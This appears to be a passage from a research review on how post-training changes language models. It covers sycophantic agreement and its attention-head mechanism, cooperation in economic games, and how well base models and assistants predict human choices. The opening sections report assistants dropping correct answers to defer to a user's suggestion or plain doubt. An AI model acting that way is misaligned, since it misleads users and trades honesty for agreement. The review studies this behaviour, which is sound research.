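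The base models may seem firm simply because their first answer is already in the text, the objection names no alternative, and repeating a letter is an easy way to continue. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half the questions, however certain it had been. A model choosing between two letters it had just seen would do much the same. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged, so the finding may not hold for every base model or format.

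Assistants also followed a named alternative on 61 to 100% of questions when it came in the second turn, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints gave up all of their most certain answers, while Qwen2.5's assistant gave up only about a quarter of its own and resisted better than its base model.

No single training stage explains these differences. The Tulu 3 models gave way to a plain objection most often after SFT, and DPO reduced this. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which Perez and colleagues had also studied, through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to the user's views, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend. The null result for RLHF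 in the original opinion test therefore does not extend to every kind of sycophancy.

### The components that carry an opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the source of this behaviour. They chose questions that it answered correctly by itself but incorrectly after a user suggested a wrong answer. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer:

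effect = (d_copied − d_opinion) / (d_plain − d_opinion)

d is the model's preference for the correct answer over the suggested one, measured in log-odds. An effect of 0 means the copied output did not change this preference, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

Two groups of attention heads contributed to the sycophantic answers. Opinion heads, in the earlier layers, carry information about which answer the user prefers. Answer retrieval heads, from layer 17 on, bring in the answer the model will give. Only the retrieval heads still matter when the prompt contains no opinion and the researchers swap the labels of two options. Copying the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

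Chen and colleagues then compared the assistant with its base model. The table gives the average effect of the ten strongest heads of each kind.

| Type of head | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Answer retrieval | 0.117 | 0.118 |

The base and post-trained models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The mechanism therefore existed before post-training, which made the opinion heads more influential and left retrieval almost unchanged.

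The figure for opinion heads probably overstates the general increase, because the researchers picked the ten heads with the strongest effects in the assistant, which favours heads whose effects grew. Across all the early heads, the slope relating the assistant's effects to the base model's was 1.33. Each effect is also measured as a share of the total shift in its model, so a doubled share doesn't mean that an opinion influences the assistant twice as strongly. The result can therefore be consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training hardly changed this influence in Llama 3.1.

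The base model's prompt contained the bare statement "The answer is (B)" rather than a user's opinion, because a base model has no fixed convention for who "I" refers to. The assistant received the same statement inside its chat template. The shared heads may therefore respond to any claim about the answer, and post-training could later adapt this response to users' opinions.

Plain doubt seems to work differently from a stated opinion, which supports the view that deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection are separate behaviours. When the user proposed another answer in a second turn, eight of the assistant's ten most important early attention heads were the same as in the original test. When the user only asked whether the assistant was sure, four were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress the answer it had just given.

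Assistants also differ greatly in how often doubt changes their answers. On questions they could answer reliably, it did so in 38.6% of cases for Llama 3.1, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B. Chen and colleagues did not look for the suppressing heads in Llama's base model. Looking for them there could show whether post-training creates this response to doubt or strengthens something already present after pretraining, as it does with stated opinions.

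## How do base and chat models play ultimatum, dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games?

In economic games, a player who gives more to others keeps less, whereas a model gives up nothing by agreeing with a user or praising its own group. Economists have run these games with people for decades, so researchers can compare a model's choices with human ones. The comparison is imperfect because people usually play for real money, while a model only completes a text that mentions money.

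### The four games and how people play them

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. In the trust game, an investor sends part of an endowment to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as they like. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

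| Game | A purely self-interested player | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gives nothing | Usually give something |
| Ultimatum | Offers the smallest possible amount and accepts any offer | Offer about 40% and often reject low offers |
| Trust | Returns nothing as trustee, so sends nothing as investor | Send about 50% and return about 37% of the tripled amount |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Defects | Cooperate about 37% of the time |

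Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collects the human averages for the last three games from earlier research, including a meta-study of 37 papers on the ultimatum game. On these averages, an investor in the trust game who sends $5 of a $10 endowment, which becomes $15, gets back about $5.55, a profit of only about $0.55. For the dictator game, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, cite a review in which people routinely gave significantly more than nothing.

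*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore always earns 1 + p more. Against someone who cooperates 37% of the time, defecting earns 2.48 on average and cooperating earns 1.11. But two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

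Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and both players defect forever once either has defected. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. If the players know which round is the last, defection is best in that round. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so defection is best there too, and so on back to the first round. People don't fully follow this logic. According to Affonso, their cooperation declines over the rounds but is typically still between 10 and 20% in the last one.

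### Early experiments with GPT-3 and its successors

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) were among the first to use the ultimatum game with language models. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) reports that they got human-like responses from text-davinci-002. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) instead attributes those responses to GPT-4 and describes the earlier models as poor, perhaps because Phelps and Russell read a different version of the study. Both models had received post-training, so the human-like responses came from a tuned model in either case. Phelps and Russell also say that the models predicted whether a recipient would accept an offer, which is a different task from playing the game. Shapira and colleagues also test prediction of other people's moves.

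Horton's "Homo Silicus" study gave models choices between two fixed divisions of money, taken from an experiment with people. In one, the model could keep 600 and give the other player 300, or keep 500 and give 700. As Phelps and Russell describe it, models told to care only about their own payoff tended to choose the selfish option, and other personas also had the expected effects. The personas affected only newer models, not older versions of GPT-3, but the older and newer models may have differed in size as well as tuning.

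Chan and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned GPT-3 models on multiple-choice questions based on 786 short stories with the structure of a game. Some of the stories were written by people and some by text-davinci-002. In the dictator stories, for example, the options were a generous, an equal and a stingy split. Larger instruction-tuned models chose equal splits, cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and rejected stingy offers more often than smaller ones. The base models' choices hardly changed with size. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning plays a crucial role.

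The base models' flat trend could also mean that they were guessing, since the researchers counted only the probability on the listed options. The prisoner's dilemma stories were also poor. When the researchers rechecked 20 of the generated ones, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' approval in 85% of cases. Before the researchers removed the faulty ones, many of the human-written stories described other games in which defecting is not always best. Some of the apparent cooperation may therefore have been ordinary self-interest.

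Later work in 2023 mostly studied assistants with personas. Guo told GPT-4 to pretend to be a human who cared about maximizing payoffs and thinking strategically, and varied one phrase to add a concern for either fairness or selfishness. In the ultimatum game, pairs of these players divided $100 in each of five rounds. Fair proposers offered about $40 on average, close to the human figure, and selfish ones about $30. When the proposer was selfish, fair responders rejected 17.8% of offers and selfish responders 5.0%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed high only when both players were fair.

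Guo also had GPT-4 classify the players' stated reasons. In the first four rounds, players cited reputation for nearly all of their cooperation and altruism for less than 20% of it. Some players cooperated in the last round because they mistakenly reasoned that defecting might provoke the other player to defect in the same round. Phelps and Russell tested GPT-3.5 and found that personas worked better in the one-shot dictator game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

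### Base and post-trained versions in repeated games

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested three checkpoints from each of seven series of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after SFT, and a later "aligned" checkpoint after DPO or reinforcement learning. Copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The models wrote a rationale before each choice.

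Their prisoner's dilemma has three players, who each start a round with 2 points. Cooperating costs a player c points and gives b points to each of the other two. If b and c are both 0.6, everyone gets 2.6 when all cooperate and 2.0 when nobody does, but a lone defector gets 3.2. The table shows how often the models cooperated when b equalled c and the models saw up to 40 past rounds. The last column is for Assurance, a game in which joining a project pays 3.6 if enough others join and nothing if they don't, while staying out always pays 3. A self-interested player who expects the others to join should join too.

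| Model series | Dilemma: base | Dilemma: SFT | Dilemma: aligned | Assurance: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B → Nemotron-Cascade | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 99.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 89.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 41.7% | 28.7% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B → Zephyr | 50.0% | 26.1% | 13.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Tulu 3 | 81.1% | 14.2% | 6.5% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96.1% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 99.2% |
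| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 99.1% |
| Average | 52.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 85.7% |

On average, post-training cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from about half of choices to about a tenth, and most of the drop occurred during SFT. With 40 visible rounds, models from both post-training stages also cooperated less on average than the base models in the trust game and the four other two-option games.

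### Cooperation or a favourite option?

The base models differ widely around the average, and several hardly seem to respond to the game. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in all five games where every player has the same two options, whatever the payoffs. But it was uncooperative in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus. High claims are cooperative in this game, and the model's claims averaged only about 4% of the way from the lowest to the highest. A preference for the first option would explain both results if the prompts listed the cooperative action and the lowest claim first.

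InternLM2's base model cooperated between 35 and 46% of the time in all five games, whatever the payoffs. This looks more like slightly biased guessing than a social preference. Only the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had sharply different cooperation rates between games. They almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, and nearly always cooperated in Assurance.

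In those two series, cooperation in the dilemma was already close to zero before post-training. This doesn't show that ordinary human text teaches models to defect, because OLMo 3's midtraining data, and probably Qwen's pretraining data, include assistant-style text. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pool that benefits everyone, Qwen3's cooperation rate rose after SFT, from 13–18% to 45–64%. The large average fall in the dilemma comes from the other five series, and at least some of it probably reflects models learning to respond to the payoffs.

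The result that Liu and colleagues emphasize holds up better. Across the six games with two options, increasing the visible history from 2 to 40 rounds lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 in the aligned models. They call this decline the memory curse. Some base models, such as SmolLM2's, almost always give the same answer and so cannot show such a decline. But cooperation also fell more after post-training in the two series whose base models did answer differently across games. In OLMo 3, it changed by +1.7 points in the base model, −13.5 after SFT and −8.9 in the aligned version. In Qwen3, the changes were −6.0, −10.9 and −19.7. One possible mechanism is that post-trained models stop cooperating after a partner defects and are slow to start again, so each defection leads to more.

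Post-training does not always lower cooperation. Reinforcement learning on instruction following raised Nemotron-Cascade's average cooperation over five games from 38.6% to 53.1%, above the base model's 46.0%. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used SFT to train one model that mostly maximized its own payoff and another that cooperated more than 90% of the time in some versions of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves after the other. The training examples can therefore determine whether SFT raises or lowers cooperation. This may be one reason why instruction-tuned GPT-3 models looked more cooperative in the 2023 stories while SFT made most of the recent models less cooperative. The setups also differed, since the stories involved single choices and the recent models played 200 rounds.

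The *Coopshift* experiments provide little evidence about the size of offers. They include no ultimatum or dictator game, and in their trust game an investor decides only whether to invest, and two trustees decide only whether to return a fixed amount. All three decide at the same time, and the published rate averages over them. That rate can't be compared with the human figures of 50% sent and 37% returned. Almost all the evidence on offers comes from post-trained models.

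### Reasoning before the choice

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models with and without explicit reasoning played one-shot games 100 times each. The title refers to an experiment in which people who decided faster cooperated more, though psychologists still dispute how to interpret that finding. Each pair of figures gives the result without reasoning first, then the result with reasoning.

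| Models | Dictator: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% |

Reasoning made every model less generous in the dictator game. It nearly eliminated cooperation in Google's models and greatly reduced it in OpenAI's, but hardly changed it in Claude. DeepSeek-V3 was already defecting without reasoning. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with and without extended thinking. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them.

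Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. In a public goods game, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% after 15 reasoning steps. But GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest". The drop may therefore come partly from how the model framed the problem, not only from longer reasoning.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar drop in cooperation in three larger assistants, Llama 3 70B and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. All three always cooperated when they had to answer immediately. After step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B almost never cooperated, and the Qwen models cooperated roughly 15 to 20% of the time. Llama 3 8B almost always defected, with or without reasoning.

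These results complicate the comparison with base models, because every model in *Coopshift* had to write a rationale first, and a post-trained model is more likely to use it to analyse the payoffs. Part of the fall in cooperation after SFT may therefore come from reasoning, which an experiment without the rationale could test.

Reasoning had less consistent effects on willingness to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado seem to have measured the smallest share a model would accept. This was lower for o1 (7%) than for GPT-4o (10%), but higher for R1 (22%) than for DeepSeek-V3 (10%). A purely self-interested player would accept any offer, so reasoning doesn't always move a model towards self-interest.

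### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso tested 25 assistants from seven developers in 38 games, including repeated games against one another and against fixed strategies such as always defecting. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. Their coordination rates had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.06. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

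A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69 to 71.5% of the time, but its small Haiku models did so about 40% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. At OpenAI, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The abstract describes this as a fall over four generations, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall may have more to do with model size than with a change in OpenAI's approach.

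The models also behaved differently in the last of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56% of the time, far more than people typically do. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, which is how a player would act if it cooperated only for the sake of its reputation.

In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the total, at or above the human average, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining, so a high cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence that a model is generous in general.

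Affonso attributes the differences between developers' assistants to their training pipelines, which is plausible. But a pipeline includes pretraining, and the study tested no base models, so it can't show which stage of training caused the differences.

Cooperation rates also depend heavily on the experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas and in 8.3% of Affonso's trials. The two experiments differed in repetition, opponents and wording, and any of these could have affected the rates. For instance, a model may defect more often when many of its opponents defect.

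### A fair split or a familiar answer?

These games and their usual results appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recognize the game and repeat a standard answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by changing how they presented the prisoner's dilemma. The larger assistants still cooperated unanimously when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". On 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model cooperated consistently in any dilemma. The models weren't good strategists in these games either, with Qwen2.5 72B coming close to an equilibrium in 42% of them and Llama 3 70B in none.

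Affonso used labels such as "Option J" and "Option F" and still found high cooperation rates in several models, so familiar words don't explain all cooperation. But those prompts kept the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, which a capable model could recognize. The story around the game can also outweigh the payoffs. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment in which GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate when the prisoner's dilemma was presented as a chat between friends, and at the minimum rate when it was presented as a business meeting or another professional setting.

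The dictator game has the same problem in a simpler form. GPT-4o gave away exactly half in 99% of trials, which is consistent with following a norm of fairness, but also with "half" just being the most common answer to a question about sharing. The lower shares with reasoning show that the answer can change, but they don't explain why the model chooses half.

Horton's choices offer a better test, because the model must choose between keeping 600 and giving 300 or keeping 500 and giving 700, and neither option is an equal split. Researchers could vary the amounts to find out how much a model will give up to help the other player or to reduce the gap between them. For base models, the test should also include choices in which one option is better for both players. A base model that doesn't reliably take that option has probably not understood the game, so its generous choices elsewhere would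 be weak evidence of generosity.

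## Which predicts human play better, the base model or the assistant?

The fall in cooperation after post-training doesn't show whether assistants have become better or worse at predicting people, because playing a game well and predicting how people play it are different skills. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate about 37% of the time. A purely self-interested player, who always defects, would be right about roughly 63% of people if it expected everyone else to defect too, while a player that always cooperates and expects the same of others would be right about roughly 37%. A good predictor would put the chance of cooperation at 37% and, in a repeated game, adjust it based on previous rounds.

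Shapira and colleagues tested prediction directly with their 120 matched pairs and 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which can lose value with each round. In the persuasion games, a seller recommends a product and the buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The fourth kind consists of ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

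### Scoring the predictions

The researchers gave each model the game up to a person's decision. They used the answer-token readout, so the prediction for an offer is the probability of "accept" divided by the combined probability of "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these predictions with the actual decisions, coded as 1 or 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison for that kind of game. They kept a pair only if both models met the 80% minimum described earlier and at least one model's correlation reached 0.3.

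A model can score well on correlation by distinguishing likely acceptances from unlikely ones, even if its percentages are wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of generous offers and 20% of stingy ones, and both kinds are equally common. A model that predicts 95% for generous offers and 90% for stingy ones gets the same correlation as one that predicts 80% and 20%. That correlation is only 0.6, because individual decisions remain uncertain even when the percentages are right.

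| Game | Base wins to assistant wins | Without the two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 100 to 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 87 to 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 94 to 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | 99 to 21 |
| Total | 213 to 22 | 380 to 100 |

The base models won 9.7 comparisons for each one they lost, but this lead fell to about 5 to 1 when both models received the same prompt format. The 9.7 figure also depends on the filters, which removed 245 of the 480 possible comparisons. Without them, the base models still lead by 3.8 to 1.

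### How much better are the base models?

In the published correlations, the gap between the base model and the assistant is wide in bargaining and negotiation and often small in the repeated matrix games. A count of wins doesn't show this difference. Each cell below gives the base model's correlation, then the assistant's. The last column covers a separate test, choices between lotteries.

| Model | Bargaining | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
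|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → −0.03 | 0.35 → −0.02 | 0.41 → −0.15 | 0.19 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.38 → 0.04 | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.69 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 → −0.14 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.48 → 0.16 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.39 → 0.04 | 0.23 → −0.01 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.75 |

In bargaining, the median gap grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games it grew from 0.04 to 0.11. The base models are still weak predictors, since none reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

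The 120 comparisons are also not fully independent. Qwen models make up 32 of the pairs, some pairs share a model, and all the pairs predict the same human decisions. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, people played against a language model, but the researchers gave it a name and did not tell players it was a model. Players in the matrix games knew they might face either a person or a program. People may respond differently to offers and messages from another person.

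### Where the assistants win

The result reversed in games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 generated games with two options per player and about 93,000 human decisions. The assistants predicted the decisions better in 57 comparisons and the base models in 14 (4.1 to 1), and the assistants were ahead in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent, the assistants predicted better in 62 comparisons and the base models in 28 (2.2 to 1).

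A similar reversal appeared within the repeated games:

| Game | First round: base to assistant | Later rounds: base to assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The assistants' first-round lead is statistically significant only in bargaining. The base models' lead in later rounds is much clearer.

The paper's one-shot result conflicts with its table of individual pairs, and the paper does not explain why. In the table, every model's correlation with human choices in these games is at most 0.16, so no pair would pass the 0.3 filter, and neither kind of model is clearly ahead. The table is probably wrong, because according to the text, both people's choices and the models' predictions correlate with the game-theoretic solution. The 4.1 to 1 ratio needs some caution until someone resolves the conflict.

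The lottery result depends on the model family. Among Qwen's 32 pairs, the base model has the higher correlation in 21, the assistant in 8, and 3 are tied to two decimal places. The assistants' overall lead therefore comes from other families, often from pairs whose base model predicted lottery choices very poorly, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Those base models may have been bad at comparing the gambles. Qwen's base models, whose pretraining probably included more assistant-style text, could already compare them, and post-training mostly made their predictions slightly worse.

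### What people endorse and what they do

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a normative bias. Raters reward answers that seem fair, cooperative or sensible, so post-training shifts a model towards what people endorse. In a one-shot game or a lottery, people's choices are often close to a textbook answer, so this shift helps the model predict them. Over several rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. A base model has learned this behaviour from text, but post-training may have made it less probable.

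The best direct evidence comes from the one-shot games. For each game, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for the assistants' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. The assistant was closer to equilibrium than the base model in 59 of 76 pairs.

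However, this explanation uses "normative" to mean both equilibrium play and play that people approve of. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, while raters who value cooperation would presumably prefer the opposite. Predictions closer to equilibrium are evidence that assistants predict more strategically rational play, not nicer play. Shapira and colleagues also did not ask raters which moves they approved of. A direct test would collect such ratings and check whether the assistants' errors in later rounds lean towards the approved moves.

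General damage from post-training is a less likely cause, because damaged models should have done worse everywhere, including on lotteries. The base models also kept their lead when the question was what a participant had decided, and when the prompt described the player as selfish, fair-minded or guided by gut feeling. So answering for themselves doesn't fully explain why the assistants did worse.

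Sharper probabilities are a more serious alternative explanation, since preference optimization can concentrate a model's answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that in rock-paper-scissors, base models typically put about half their probability on one move, while post-trained models were more predictable. But sharpening keeps predictions in the same order. It can weaken a correlation by removing the differences between likely and very likely acceptances, but it is unlikely to turn Llama 3.1 70B's correlation of 0.39 in bargaining into its assistant's −0.27, which means the assistant tended to expect acceptance where people refused.

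The base models may also lead because they use the game history differently, which is harder to rule out. They lead only once there is a history, and base models are good at continuing patterns. If a player has rejected three offers, a model can predict another rejection without understanding the player's motives. Bargaining also reaches later rounds only when someone has turned down an offer, so those rounds contain a larger share of stubborn players than the first. Comparing the models with a simple rule that predicts each player will repeat their last move would show how much of the lead comes from such patterns.

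Shapira and colleagues tried removing the dialogue history from the prompt, but at most five pairs then passed the filters. The assistants probably don't ignore the history, since post-trained models reacted more strongly than base models to a longer record of play in the cooperation experiments described above. The assistants may wrongly predict how people react to the history, which would fit the normative explanation, or they may have trouble following a long transcript.

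### A test on hundreds of experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss across a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in experiments on gambling, memory, language, moral judgment and economic games. Shapira and colleagues used some of the same games, so the two studies overlap a little.

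For each response, they calculated −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. They expressed the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. The base models' average advantage was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models that also process images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

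The format was also fair to the assistants. The main results use plain text without a chat template because every kind of model predicted better that way.

Unlike correlation, this score penalizes overconfidence heavily. If 70% of people choose one of two options, a model that gives that option 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39. Both models rate the same option as most likely, so they are equally accurate. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured how often people chose the option each model rated most likely. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so more extreme probabilities can't be the only cause of their worse scores.

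The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so recent pretraining seems to be making models better at predicting people while post-training removes more of that benefit. This evidence covers only one developer's models.

Binz and colleagues found that assistants predicted people less accurately than base models in every domain, which seems to conflict with the assistants' success on lotteries and one-shot games. The prompts may explain the difference. A Psych-201 transcript includes everything the participant did earlier in the session, so even a choice between two unrelated lotteries comes with a record of that person's previous choices. If base models are better at using such a record, they should predict better than assistants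 on Psych-201 and worse when each problem is presented alone. The history would then matter more than whether the task is strategic.

Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, education and clinical diagnoses, hardly helped. It changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. A person's previous choices are probably much more informative than such details.

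Greater general ability doesn't seem to solve the problem for assistants either. *BehaviorBench* (2026) had models predict people's choices in single-round games from the same people's play in other games. The average error was 27.9 for Qwen3 4B and 25.9 for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Claude was much better at predicting ultimatum offers (an error of 12.3 against Qwen's 24.4) but worse on a game called Push/Pull (56.1 against 47.3).

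### Models trained on human choices

If the loss comes from what post-training rewards, training a model to predict human choices should reverse it. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a version of the base model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the forerunner of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices from more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The adapter released with *Centaur* (2024) is a small set of added weights, trained to predict only the tokens that recorded a participant's response. Binz and colleagues found that, on tasks outside its training data, Centaur fitted people better by 0.28, about two and a half times the average loss from instruction tuning. Further training can evidently make a model more human-like if it trains on human behaviour.

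Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the method with 14 base models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Training on human choices reduced the loss about ten times as much as using a larger model did. It lowered the loss of Qwen3 0.6B from 0.731 to 0.528, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to a person's actual choice from about 48% to 59%. After the same training, the loss of Qwen3 14B was only 0.019 lower than that of Qwen3 0.6B.

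Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data. Only three of the 14 trained models beat the original Qwen3 14B on these, although most of the 14 were much smaller than it. The training therefore taught small models a good deal about familiar experiments but did not make up for what a larger model had learned in pretraining.

Critics suspect that such models mainly continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging Centaur requires a close look at its training data. Oh and Gobet tested the suspicion by removing parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measuring how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

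R = (log k − L₁) / (log k − L₀)

Here k is the number of options, L₀ is the loss with the full prompt and L₁ is the loss with the reduced one. R was 0.84 when the prompt left out the instructions. It fell to −0.12, worse than guessing, when phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of the stimuli and outcomes. It was −0.26 when the prompt contained little more than the earlier choices.

The models clearly used what participants saw. But they had been trained only on full prompts, so the unfamiliar format may have caused part of the collapse. A model trained from the start on choice histories alone would better test how well those histories predict human play.

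Oh and Gobet chose base models partly because of the findings of Binz and colleagues, and did not train assistants for comparison. It is therefore still unknown how much starting from a base model rather than an assistant matters for predicting how people play games. The closest evidence is the survey experiment described earlier, in which the chat version of Llama 2 7B did almost as well as its base model after the same training, but did worse on a new survey.

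Asking an assistant what percentage of people would accept an offer might also predict human play better than reading the assistant's own probability of accepting. Estimates of this kind worked better for survey answers in the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues. If the same is true for games, the assistants still have information about how people play that their own probabilities of accepting don't reflect.
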